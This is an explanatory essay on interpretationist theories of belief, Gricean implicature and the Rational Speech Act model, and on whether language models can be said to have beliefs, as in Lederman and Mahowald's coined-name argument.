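# Interpretationism as a method for ascribing beliefs to language models

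## How interpretationism gets from words to beliefs

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person, an animal or a machine has the beliefs and desires that the best overall theory of its behaviour ascribes to it. Philosophers developed it from the 1960s onwards with human speakers in mind, and some now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A belief ascription, the claim that a given speaker believes a given proposition, is part of a theory of everything the speaker says and does. The evidence bears on that theory as a whole, so an ascription never rests on a single utterance.

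The main rival to interpretationism is representationalism, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge has, roughly, something in their head that represents milk in the fridge and that combines with thirst to send them to the kitchen. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compared belief on this view to a viral infection: an observer can make good guesses from outside, but the fact is internal, and a better science of the brain could in principle show those guesses to be wrong. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, reports that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists accept some version of representationalism, usually functionalism, which identifies a belief by the job it does inside a cognitive system. Interpretationists hold instead that once a theory captures how someone acts and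 speaks, and how they would act and speak in other circumstances, there is no further fact about what they believe.

A thought experiment by Christopher Peacocke, which Byrne retells in *Interpretivism*, shows how the two views differ. A computer on Mars operates a human body that has no brain. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditionals, each specifying what a typical human with a certain history would do under a certain stimulus, so the body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs. Representationalists can easily explain why, since nothing in the list plays the role of a belief. Interpretationists must either accept that the body has beliefs or count some facts about its insides as evidence. Byrne thinks Peacocke's conclusion is debatable and points out that interpretationists can take the second option anyway. If they do, they must explain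 which internal features disqualify a system from having beliefs, and why.

### Solving for meaning and belief together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the view its best-known method. He imagined a radical interpreter, who must make sense of a speaker without any prior knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs. She has the speaker's utterances and the circumstances in which they occur, and Davidson assumed she can also tell which sentences the speaker holds true. The trouble, Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, is that a person holds a sentence true because of both what it means to him and what he believes. Suppose he holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past. The word probably has to do with rabbits if he believes that a rabbit is running past, but it may not if he believes something else about the situation. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas,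 in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the result as a circle, in which the interpreter needs the meaning to find the belief and vice versa.

Davidson took his solution from decision theory, which has the same problem with choices in place of sentences. Suppose that carrying an umbrella would annoy a commuter by 1 unit and a soaking would annoy her by L units. Let p be her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1. Carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever p × L is greater than 1. A commuter with a credence of 0.5 who minds a soaking at 3 units takes the umbrella, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A commuter with a credence of 0.05 who minds a soaking at 30 units also takes it, because 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Someone who saw only that both took umbrellas couldn't tell which commuter had which credence. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a way to hold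 one of the two quantities fixed while solving for the other, and Davidson wanted an equivalent method for language.

Davidson held belief fixed. The interpreter assumes, until she finds evidence against it, that the speaker mostly shares her beliefs and reasons roughly as she does. This is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as largely rational and right, other things equal. She can then match sentences to surroundings. If rabbits regularly prompt the speaker to say "Gavagai", she takes the sentence to be about rabbits, and she works from such simple cases to sentences that have less to do with the visible scene. She ascribes a mistake when perfect agreement would make the speaker's conduct look irrational. Davidson saw charity as a requirement of interpretation, not a kindness. He held that disagreement makes sense only against a background of massive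 agreement, so that an interpreter who refuses the assumption cannot identify any beliefs, including false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, the logical fit among a speaker's beliefs, and correspondence, their fit with the world as the interpreter sees it.

Critics have questioned the starting point. Ellis searched Davidson's writings for a reason to think that the conditions of successful interpretation reveal the nature of belief, and found that the arguments mostly presuppose that interpretation can reach the whole of the mind. This leaves the assumption unsupported, though not refuted. Critics also object to using sentences held true as the data. Amoretti and colleagues note that holding a sentence true is already an attitude with a content, and Byrne argues that Davidson, by his own standards, should have started from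 bodily movements and sounds. This matters in practice because people also produce sentences while reciting, joking, acting and lying, and someone has to rule these out before recording a sentence as held true.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the problem from a speaker's sentences to the whole person. The task is to work out the beliefs, desires and truth conditions of the sentences of a man named Karl from every physical fact about him, including his past and what he would do in situations that never arise. Six principles constrain the answer. Under Charity, in Lewis's refined version, Karl has roughly the beliefs we would have formed on his evidence, including understandable errors. Rationalization requires that his attitudes give him good reasons for what his body does, ideally by making it the option with the highest expected utility. Truthfulness connects his attitudes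 to meanings. If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, Karl wants not to utter it when no lion is present and expects the same of the people he talks to. Generativity requires that the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. Under Manifestation, Karl's dispositions to speak must normally reveal his beliefs unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive. The Triangle principle requires that a belief have the same strength whether we state it in his language or in ours.

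Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about what an interpreter should work out first. As Lewis reconstructed it, Davidson's procedure starts from the sentences Karl believes. Lewis thought this gave too much weight to language as a way of expressing beliefs, and too little to language as a social practice and to beliefs shown in wordless action. He suspected that the linguistic part of the problem alone might be severely indeterminate, even if the full problem has a fairly definite solution. He preferred to start with attitudes, fit them to all of Karl's behaviour, of which speech is only a part, and then work out meanings. An interpreter of a chatbot that only answers questions has very little besides sentences to work from, which puts her close to the position Lewis distrusted. She has somewhat more to work from when a model operates software on a user's behalf.

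Dennett reached a similar view by starting from prediction. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up (the physical stance) or from what it was designed to do, as everyone does with an alarm clock (the design stance). One can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly (the intentional stance). Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. His main rule is to ascribe belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs are allowed, but each needs a special history, such as a lie from a trusted friend. He applied the strategy to chess computers and, in a more limited way, to thermostats. He also warned that putting convictions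 into words often makes them more precise than they were before. Similarly, a customer who orders baked beans does not usually have a number of beans in mind, and if a waiter insisted on one, the answer would be more exact than the customer's desire.

These philosophers do not agree on the label. Dennett used "interpretationism" for the cruder idea that belief is relative to an observer's interests, and claimed to be a realist as well. Byrne defines "interpretivism" in terms of an ideal human interpreter and holds that, on this view, it is a priori that the interpreter's judgements about a subject's beliefs match the facts. His definition excludes Lewis, who used the interpreter only to dramatise a question about how physical facts determine mental ones. The broader usage covers all of them. It says that a subject has the beliefs that the best theory ascribes to it, even if nobody exists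 to hold that theory.

### The method in four steps

An example from the British philosopher Paul Grice illustrates how interpretation gets from words to beliefs. A driver standing beside his car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. She replies that there is a garage round the corner.

1. Record what the speaker asserts, accepts and rejects, and which sentences she treats as following from which. This pattern is her inferential practice. It includes the remark about the garage and also how she would respond to "So I can fill up there?"
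2. Assign meanings. In her mouth "garage" means a business that sells fuel, and not the outbuilding where a family keeps its car.
3. Add pragmatic assumptions, which are assumptions about how she uses sentences: that she is sincere, for instance, and that she says what bears on the driver's problem.
4. Read off her beliefs, and compare the whole theory with its rivals. So far she believes that there is a garage nearby and that it is open, or at least may be. On a rival theory she is a prankster who knows that the place shut years ago. The rival keeps the same words and the same meanings, changes only the third step, and ends with a different set of beliefs.

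The interpreter can't carry out the steps just once and in order, because deciding whether the passer-by is sincere requires some idea of what she wants and believes, which the procedure was supposed to provide. Lewis therefore built a loop into his version of Davidson's method. The interpreter starts with a tentative set of beliefs, uses it to screen out occasions for deceit, solves for the rest, and then checks whether the screening still holds.

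Grice's account of conversation, which he presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967, supplies much of what goes into the third step. He observed that speakers routinely convey more than their words literally mean, and he called the surplus implicature. "Some passed", for instance, usually conveys that not all did. Grice traced such effects to a cooperative principle, by which each party makes the contribution that the shared purpose of the talk requires at that stage. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

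- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose calls for, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A hearer assumes that the speaker is following these maxims and asks what she must think for her remark to comply. A garage she knew to be shut would be no use to the driver, so a cooperative speaker who mentions it must think it may be open. She can cancel this suggestion without contradicting herself by adding "but it closes at six", which is one test that separates an implicature from literal meaning. The first maxim of Quality comes close to what philosophers call a norm of assertion, a rule about when one may assert something. It permits the step from "she said it" to "she believes it". If a speaker follows the maxims only sometimes or not at all, an interpreter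 who assumes she follows them will credit her with beliefs she lacks.

An interpreter chooses between theories of a speaker by weighing several virtues. The most obvious is predictive success, which covers what the speaker will do as well as what she will say. Another is charity, which favors theories that make the speaker's beliefs true or reasonable. Dennett mentions a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar, asked whether rabbits are birds, heard that they are not, swore and hung up. Perhaps he had believed that they were, but we would want a good explanation before accepting that. Simplicity limits charity. Suppose that a man says "It is raining" on one dry Tuesday. An interpreter could make his sentence true by deciding that in his language "raining" means "raining, or dry on that particular Tuesday". Treating all his errors this way would make every sentence he utters true, but it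 would fill the dictionary with exceptions, and Lewis's demand for finite and uniform rules counts against it. The virtues can conflict, and Lewis asked only for a satisfactory balance, without giving weights.

This method presupposes that the speaker's inferential practice is stable, meaning that it stays the same across rewordings, contexts and occasions, except where a change of evidence or purpose explains the difference. With a stable practice, a theory that fits last week's remarks has a good chance of fitting next week's, whereas without one, each new remark may favour a different theory.

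### When two theories tie

Often two theories fit everything an interpreter has observed so far. This is underdetermination, which is common in any science, and more observation may resolve it. For example, the passer-by's answers to follow-up questions would soon rule out the prankster theory. Indeterminacy is the stronger condition in which no possible evidence would decide between the theories.

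W. V. O. Quine, whose work on translation shaped Davidson's, argued that indeterminacy is widespread in language. For example, "gavagai" could be translated as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so a speaker's assent in the presence of rabbits supports both translations equally. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

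Interpretationism extends the same conclusion to belief. A speaker believes a proposition just in case the best overall theory ascribes it. Suppose that one theory ascribes it and another denies it, and that the two are equally good on all possible evidence. Then neither is the best, and the view leaves nothing else that could make one of them right. A representationalist can reply that an internal state might settle the matter even if it never affected behaviour, but this reply is unavailable to an interpretationist who counts only behaviour. On Davidson's account, as Ellis reports it, each of the tied theories captures everything relevant. Byrne adds that, given two exact duplicates in identical surroundings, an interpreter should treat both as indeterminate rather than credit one with the belief and deny it to the other.

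Philosophers disagree about how often such ties occur. According to Curry, Davidson thought the remaining differences were as harmless as the difference between measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. Dennett accepted that two schemes might predict equally well over the long run and still conflict on crucial cases, though he expected this to be negligible in practice. Lewis was more hopeful that there would be only one perfect solution. If someone proved to him that the known constraints allow two, differing in beliefs, desires or truth conditions, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. This is an article of faith, as he acknowledged by calling it a credo. It also leaves open a case he found hard to deny, in which no theory satisfies every constraint and different compromises give different answers. A speaker with erratic usage seems more likely to present this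 case than a tie between two theories that satisfy every constraint.

Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had posed the problem in too individualistic a way, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Considering a population supplies more facts to constrain the answer. But the draft paper *Of mice and madmen* argues that if a state's typical role in a population determines what the state is, then anyone can be assigned any internally consistent set of beliefs and desires by choosing a suitable population. Lewis's defenders have to say which population is the right one, and there is no customary choice for a new kind of speaker.

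### Whose standard of "best"?

Interpreters may disagree about what makes a theory the best one, even when no two theories tie. Curry begins with a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday, recites the creed and keeps telling her Bible study group that she is not so sure about Easter. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest gives more weight to her life in the church and concludes that she believes in it. Curry stipulates that the two agree about everything she does, thinks and feels.

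Each standard account uses a single norm to decide which ascription is correct. For Davidson, the correct ascription is the one that makes the parishioner most intelligible as a rational agent, and for Dennett it is the one that best predicts her behaviour. The philosopher Bruno Mölder appeals to how ordinary members of a community would interpret her if they had the public evidence. Curry thinks that none of these norms is privileged. People ascribe beliefs in order to predict and understand others, but also to judge them, keep them in line and manage reputations, and he cites psychological research suggesting that ideas of what a given belief involves vary across and within cultures. He concludes that either no norm is part of what belief is, or several are and which one applies depends on the purpose of the ascription. Either way, the parishioner may believe in the resurrection relative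 to the priest's model of that belief but not relative to the deacon's, and neither man is wrong. He compares this to colour, since a raspberry can be dull red to a person and vivid to a bear.

The research shows that people ascribe beliefs by different standards, but it does not by itself show that all of those standards are equally good. A follower of Davidson would reply that the priest and the deacon are arguing because they suppose that one of them is wrong. Curry answers that one model can be more useful than another without being more accurate. He also expects open conflict to be rare among people, because upbringing and social pressure make their models of belief much alike. There is less reason to expect such agreement about machines, since no long-settled community has worked out what a program must do to count as believing something. His argument is also limited because the priest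 and the deacon agree on all of the parishioner's dispositions, whereas much of the dispute about language models concerns what their dispositions are.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. They then train it further, using sample answers and scores from people, other models or automatic checks, until it responds like a helpful assistant. The character it presents in conversation is its persona. To generate a reply, software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely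 tokens are picked. Suppose a model asked whether some claim is true gives 0.7 to "Yes" as its first word and 0.3 to "No". At a temperature that leaves those probabilities unchanged, about three in ten new conversations will open with "No", and the sentences that follow will often defend that answer, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Many models now write out a long passage of reasoning before they reply, so much of the randomness occurs in the reasoning. Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off, because the probabilities change with the wording of the question, the developer's standing instructions and whatever came earlier in the conversation. An interpreter can therefore ask one model the same question a thousand times, each time with no memory of the last, which nobody could do with Karl, and get seven hundred answers of one kind and three hundred of the other.

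## A human speaker: how stable usage shows what "some" implies

A teacher who has just marked an exam tells a colleague, "Some of the students passed." Does she believe that not all of them did? Linguists usually take her sentence to be true if at least one student passed, so it is also true if the whole class did. Most hearers would still conclude that somebody failed. This inference is called a scalar implicature. "Some" is weaker than "all" on a scale of strength, and a speaker who picks the weaker word suggests that the sentence would be false with the stronger one.

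*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) lays out the reasoning that Grice's account attributes to the hearer. The teacher said "some" when "all" would have been relevant and more informative. If she had known that all passed, she would have said so. She is well informed about the results. So not all passed. Without the premise that she is well informed, known as the competence assumption, the hearer could conclude only that she does not know that all passed, which is equally true of a teacher who has marked only half the scripts. The assumption lets him infer a belief she has, that not all passed, rather than only a belief she lacks. The premise about what she would have said concerns her usage in a situation that may never have arisen.

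English speakers do not hear "Some passed, in fact all of them did" as a contradiction. It would be one if "some" simply meant "some but not all", so an interpreter has reason not to adopt that meaning as a way to avoid these assumptions. Grice also objected to such moves in general, because his version of Occam's razor says we should not give a word more senses than necessary. Some linguists trace the inference to an unpronounced element in the sentence that works like "only". An interpreter who agrees with them must still find out whether the teacher's sentence contained that element, and she will need much the same evidence about the teacher's usage to do so.

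### Conveyed content and Davidson's method

Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker who holds a sentence true believes what the sentence means. The interpreter tests a theory of meaning by checking whether the beliefs it implies are plausible. In an example adapted from Davidson, a theory that implies the speaker believes there is an orange in the refrigerator is better than one that implies she believes there is a hippopotamus in it.

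Peter Pagin, in *Radical Interpretation and Pragmatic Enrichment* (2017), points out that people often hold a sentence true because they believe something more specific than what it means. Someone who says "He handed her the key and she opened the door" normally believes that she opened it with that key. Someone who turns down food by saying "I have had breakfast" means breakfast today. Pagin, like other theorists, calls these additions enrichments. Unlike Grice's implicatures, they belong to what the speaker directly asserts, but they interfere with the inference from sentence to belief in a similar way. If a speaker holds true a sentence that means that p, but enriches p to q, then she believes that q.

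The interpreter's test works only if something limits the possible enrichments. Otherwise, an enrichment could make a plausible belief absurd or an absurd one plausible, and the test could fail to refute a bad theory of meaning or to support a good one. Davidson doubted that anyone could produce a serious theory of this side of language. Pagin is more optimistic. On his account, an enrichment occurs when it connects the things described more closely, provided that it is plausible and comes easily to mind. Without enrichment, the sentence about the key describes one event and then another. Adding that she used the key connects them more closely, because the first event then makes the second possible. The enriched content also entails the original, because anyone who opens a door with a key opens the door. We can therefore expect a speaker who believes the enriched content to believe the original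 too, so the interpreter can still test the original for plausibility.

Negation is a problem because it reverses the entailment. A mother tells a child with a cut finger, "You are not going to die." On the standard analysis, she means that the child will not die from the cut, which is weaker than what the sentence literally says. An interpreter who took the sentence literally would conclude that she believes her child is immortal. Pagin replies that the sentence already concerns only the near future, and the mother does believe that the child will not die soon. In his hardest case, she says the same thing knowing that the child has swallowed poison and has little time left. Pagin thinks she would be lying, although she would be telling the truth if she were asserting only that the cut will not be fatal. He concludes that under negation, enrichments like "from the cut" either do not arise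 or do not affect what the speaker asserts. He grants that intuitions about such examples may not be robust, and he leaves open whether other examples would count against his view.

The teacher's remark has the same logical form as the simpler cases, since "some but not all passed" entails "some passed". Whichever she has in mind, an interpreter can safely credit her with believing that some students passed, and can use that belief to test a theory of what "some" means when she says it. Pagin's argument does not settle whether she also believes that not all passed. It also does not cover speech in which the conveyed content replaces the literal content. A waiter who says "The ham sandwich is sitting at table 20" is talking about a customer, so an interpreter should not credit him with a belief about a seated sandwich.

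### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced a model that expresses Grice's reasoning as arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its basic version, which has three layers. In the formulas, u is an utterance, s is a possible state of the world, and "∝" means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

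- **The literal listener** discards every state in which the utterance is false. L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s), where P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false.
- **The speaker** knows the state and favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to it. S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)]), where C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α is the strength of her preference for the better utterance.
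- **The pragmatic listener** reasons backwards from the utterance to the states in which the speaker would probably have chosen it. L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

The speaker's rule corresponds to three of Grice's four groups of maxims. It excludes false utterances (Quality) and favours those that are more informative (Quantity) and take less effort to produce (Manner).

In the teacher's case, suppose there are two equally likely states, "some but not all passed" and "all passed", and two utterances, "some" and "all", each with a cost term of zero. "Some" is true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. If he hears "all", he gives "all passed" a probability of 1. The speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to L₀, the literal listener's probability for the true state, raised to the power α. If not all passed, she has to say "some",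 because "all" would be false. If all passed and α is 1, she weighs "some" at 0.5 and "all" at 1, so she says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares how likely she was to say it in each state, and gives "some but not all passed" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

A larger α makes the speaker less willing to settle for the weaker word, and the listener's conclusion becomes firmer:

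| Strength of preference (α) | How often she says "some" when all passed | Listener's probability that not all passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 in 17 | 0.94 |

These probabilities are the listener's credences about which of two beliefs the teacher holds. The teacher is certain, since the model assumes that she knows the results. If the two states start out equally likely, the listener's answer depends only on r, the rate at which she says "some" when she knows that all passed. His probability that she believes not all did is 1 / (1 + r). If she always says "some" when she knows that all passed, he learns nothing from her remark about whether anyone failed, but if she never does, he can be sure that she believes someone did. The same words can therefore support different ascriptions to teachers with different habits.

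An interpreter should treat r as the evidence and α as a convenient summary of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, finds it dubious to fit α to people's behaviour, because this seems to assume that we already know how much they value getting the message across. Multiplying those values by ten has the same effect on a speaker's choices as multiplying α by ten. As with the commuters and their umbrellas, one choice fits several combinations of belief and desire. Schwarz also doubts that one value of α fits everything a person says. It would be very odd for someone who knows that all the students passed to say that some did, but he would not be surprised if someone facing a blue square, a blue circle and a green square called the circle "blue", although "circle" would identify it and "blue" does not. If he is right, an interpreter cannot measure a speaker's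 precision with one expression and assume that it holds for the rest.

The model's predictions also depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. Degen works through a case with four cookies in which each number eaten, from none to four, is a separate state. With α still at 1, a speaker who knows that all four were eaten says "some" one time in five, compared with one in three when there are only two states. Prior expectations also matter. Suppose the exam was so easy that the listener was already 90 per cent sure everyone had passed. If the literal listener still treats the two states as equally likely, hearing "some" raises the pragmatic listener's probability that not everyone passed from 0.1 to only 0.25 when α is 1, and to about 0.65 when α is 4. People seem to give prior expectations less weight than the model does. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants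 read that someone had thrown fifteen marbles into a pool and that an onlooker reported, "Some of the marbles sank." Participants still tended to infer that some had not sunk, even though marbles almost always sink. The model can accommodate this by letting the listener conclude that something about the situation is unusual, but the basic version did not predict it.

### Finding out how a particular person uses "some"

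The most direct evidence is what the teacher says when the interpreter knows she has seen that a whole class passed. Suppose she has seen this for twenty classes, and reported nineteen of them with "all" or "everyone" and one with "some". Then r is about 0.05, and if the prior odds are equal, a listener who hears "some" can be about 95 per cent confident that she believes someone failed. Her reactions to other people are also evidence. If a colleague reports that some of a class passed when the whole class did, she may object that they all did or let it go.

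Cancellation provides further evidence. Huang and Snedeker (2018) note in *Some inferences still take time* that listeners can make sense of a sentence with "some" even when the speaker cancels the inference to "not all". If the teacher is willing to say "Some of them passed, in fact all of them did", then "not all" isn't part of what "some" means for her. The correction also suggests that she expects "some" on its own to make people think somebody failed, since she would otherwise have less reason to add it.

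Neither kind of evidence settles what she believed on this occasion. Even if exceptions occur one time in twenty, this could be one of them, so the interpreter should ask a follow-up question. "Did anyone fail?" might get the answer "Two of them", "No, they all got through" or "I haven't finished marking". The first answer confirms the ascription, the second shows that the interpreter read too much into the remark, and the third shows that the competence assumption was false. These answers are also assertions, and a teacher who was trying to mislead could give misleading answers to several questions.

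Her later conduct is stronger evidence of what she believes. Booking a room for a resit and writing to two families would suggest that she thinks not everyone passed, while ordering a certificate for every student in the class would suggest that she thinks everyone did. Actions need interpretation too, since she might book the room as a precaution before the marks are final. But that explanation also has to fit the letters to the families, her answer to the colleague and her record with earlier classes. This evidence quickly reduces the number of competing theories, provided that she uses "some" in much the same way each time.

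### Where human usage varies

People interpret "some" differently. Experimenters have long asked participants to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". Huang and Snedeker explain that a participant who answers "false" has drawn the inference to "not all", and one who answers "true" has not. According to *Some but not all speakers sometimes but not always derive scalar implicatures*, a paper from a meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, some people accept such sentences while others systematically reject them, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difference. An interpreter can still ascribe beliefs despite this variation, because a speaker's usage can be stable even if it differs from other people's. An interpreter who learns that the teacher takes "some" literally will not conclude that she believes "not all" just because she says "some". The experiments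 are also only indirect evidence of how people speak, because someone who accepts "Some elephants are mammals" from an experimenter might never choose to say it herself.

Other variation depends on what the speaker knows. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether listeners allow for this. Fifty participants read short stories. In one, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She says how many she has looked at (one, two or all three) and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then split an imaginary $100 in bets on how many of the three letters contained cheques. When Laura had looked at all three, they bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared, which suggests that ordinary listeners check the competence assumption before they rely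 on it. The main comparison left out trials in which participants disagreed with the experimenters about how much Laura knew, but an extended model that used every trial fitted the averages about equally well, with a correlation of 0.95. A second experiment, with number words, found a finer adjustment. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, participants largely ruled out a total of three but not a total of two.

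What "some" implies also depends on the question the speaker is answering. Degen reports that people are more likely to infer "not all" when the question makes "all" relevant. If the head of department asks whether all the students passed, "Some did" strongly suggests that others failed. If she asks whether any passed, the same reply suggests this less strongly, because it already answers her question.

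Politeness can make a well-informed speaker choose the weaker word. Suppose the teacher's whole class passed but most of a colleague's students failed. She might tell him "Some of mine passed" to spare his feelings. An extension of the Rational Speech Act model that Scontras and colleagues describe gives the speaker two goals, to inform the listener and to leave him believing something he would like to be true. Suppose she weighs the goals equally, α is 1, and the colleague would value the news that not all of her students passed at 1 and the news that all did at 0. The chance that she says "some" when all passed then rises from 0.33 to about 0.48. A listener who knows she is being tactful should lower his probability that not all passed from 0.75 to about 0.68. A listener who doesn't know could find out by asking her again after the colleague has left.

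## New names: the argument that models have beliefs

An interpreter who wonders what a teacher meant by "some" already assumes that the teacher has beliefs, but the same assumption about a language model needs an argument. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written. A library has no beliefs about the contents of its books, and if models are like libraries, it is a mistake to look for beliefs behind their sentences.

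In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions. It follows that any meaning in a model's text must come from the human text it learned from. They then raise a problem for bibliotechnism that attributing beliefs to models would solve.

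### How new text can inherit its meaning

A biographer who writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to the poet. The name also refers to him in every photocopy of her page, even one that a faulty copier made by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of her own words basic and the meaning of the copies derivative. Only agents (things with beliefs, desires and intentions) can produce basic meaning. Derivative meaning requires the right kind of causal link to an agent's words.

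Models routinely write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't fully explain their output. Suppose a program picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning because it is copied. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. A slightly better program takes a human sentence and swaps its names for others from the same texts. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

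Language models preserve more than grammar. Grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose that models also preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models that learn from intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model that learned from gibberish would produce gibberish. On their account, this dependence connects the words of a new sentence in a way that the random program could not. Bibliotechnism can therefore explain how new sentences, including false ones, have meaning.

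### A name nobody had used

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, give facts about them under that name and never reveal who they were. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use.

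In Lederman and Mahowald's other example, both the name and the thing it refers to are new. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. If it names a tower "Bob", no human has ever referred to that tower, because it did not exist until the model drew it. Their argument requires only that models could do this, which they say is clear, citing other researchers' experiments with pictures drawn by code.

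The argument runs as follows.

1. "Marion Starlight", as it occurs in the answer, refers to Robespierre.
2. If the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, the name must owe its reference to some human's.
3. No human use of the name in the training data can supply the reference, and no other human intention supplies it either.
4. So the model has such attitudes, or the name does not refer, or names can acquire reference in a way that standard theories do not allow.

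The third step needs the most defense because people are involved at several points between the training data and the reader. Some rate a model's answers during its later training, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also produce meaningful text, and they conjecture that such models could do the naming task well enough. The builders' intentions might also matter. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the number still stands for that temperature because the maker intended it to. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce names that refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nevertheless traces the meaning of a model's text to the intentions behind its design.

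The user is another possible source of the new name's reference, since whoever typed the request may have intended the name to stand for the person described. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds a model random prompts and happens to produce the same prompt they used. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. They find readers the most promising source. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold, roughly, that such text means whatever would let an interpreter gain the most knowledge from it. This excludes marks that the wind happens to shape like writing, because they are too random to teach anyone anything. But a frog could evolve to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn the next day's weather from the croak, but it would not be a word. Lederman and Mahowald concede that someone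 might repair the theory to exclude the frog.

### The interpretationist's solution

On a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If the model intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, this theory explains how the name refers to him. Interpretationism makes it easier to accept that the model had this intention, because the ascription only has to explain the model's behaviour well. The model doesn't need to be conscious or have a particular internal state.

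Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (the range of circumstances it makes predictions about) and its tractability (how easily people can derive those predictions). "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to apply but has no power, since nothing independent of the fall indicates when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" has more power, because it predicts that she will not want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow. An explanation from atomic physics would be more accurate but less tractable, since nobody could use it to predict what a friend will order.

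They make the same comparison for models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features, the model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The model's internal numbers completely explain this answer in principle, but it is far easier in practice to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such professors. They argue that better tools for studying a model's insides would not remove this advantage, just as neuroscience has not made it pointless to explain what people do by their beliefs.

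They claim only that interpretationists have a case for thinking that models have beliefs, and that the coined names add some evidence. They also have some sympathy for keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the coined names refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further and argue that the outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the right intentions. Since the link between intention and meaning can be used to argue in either direction, a reader's verdict will depend on whether she is more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers or that the model has no intentions.

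### Does a coined name require a belief?

A variant of the name-swapping program could take a biography of Robespierre and replace his name throughout with one assembled from random syllables. The new name would seem to refer to Robespierre because it appears wherever his name did, even if someone had started the program by accident. Nobody would say that the program believes anything about the French Revolution. So a new name can take over the reference of an old one without anyone intending it, and sensitivity to context may be enough to explain "Marion Starlight".

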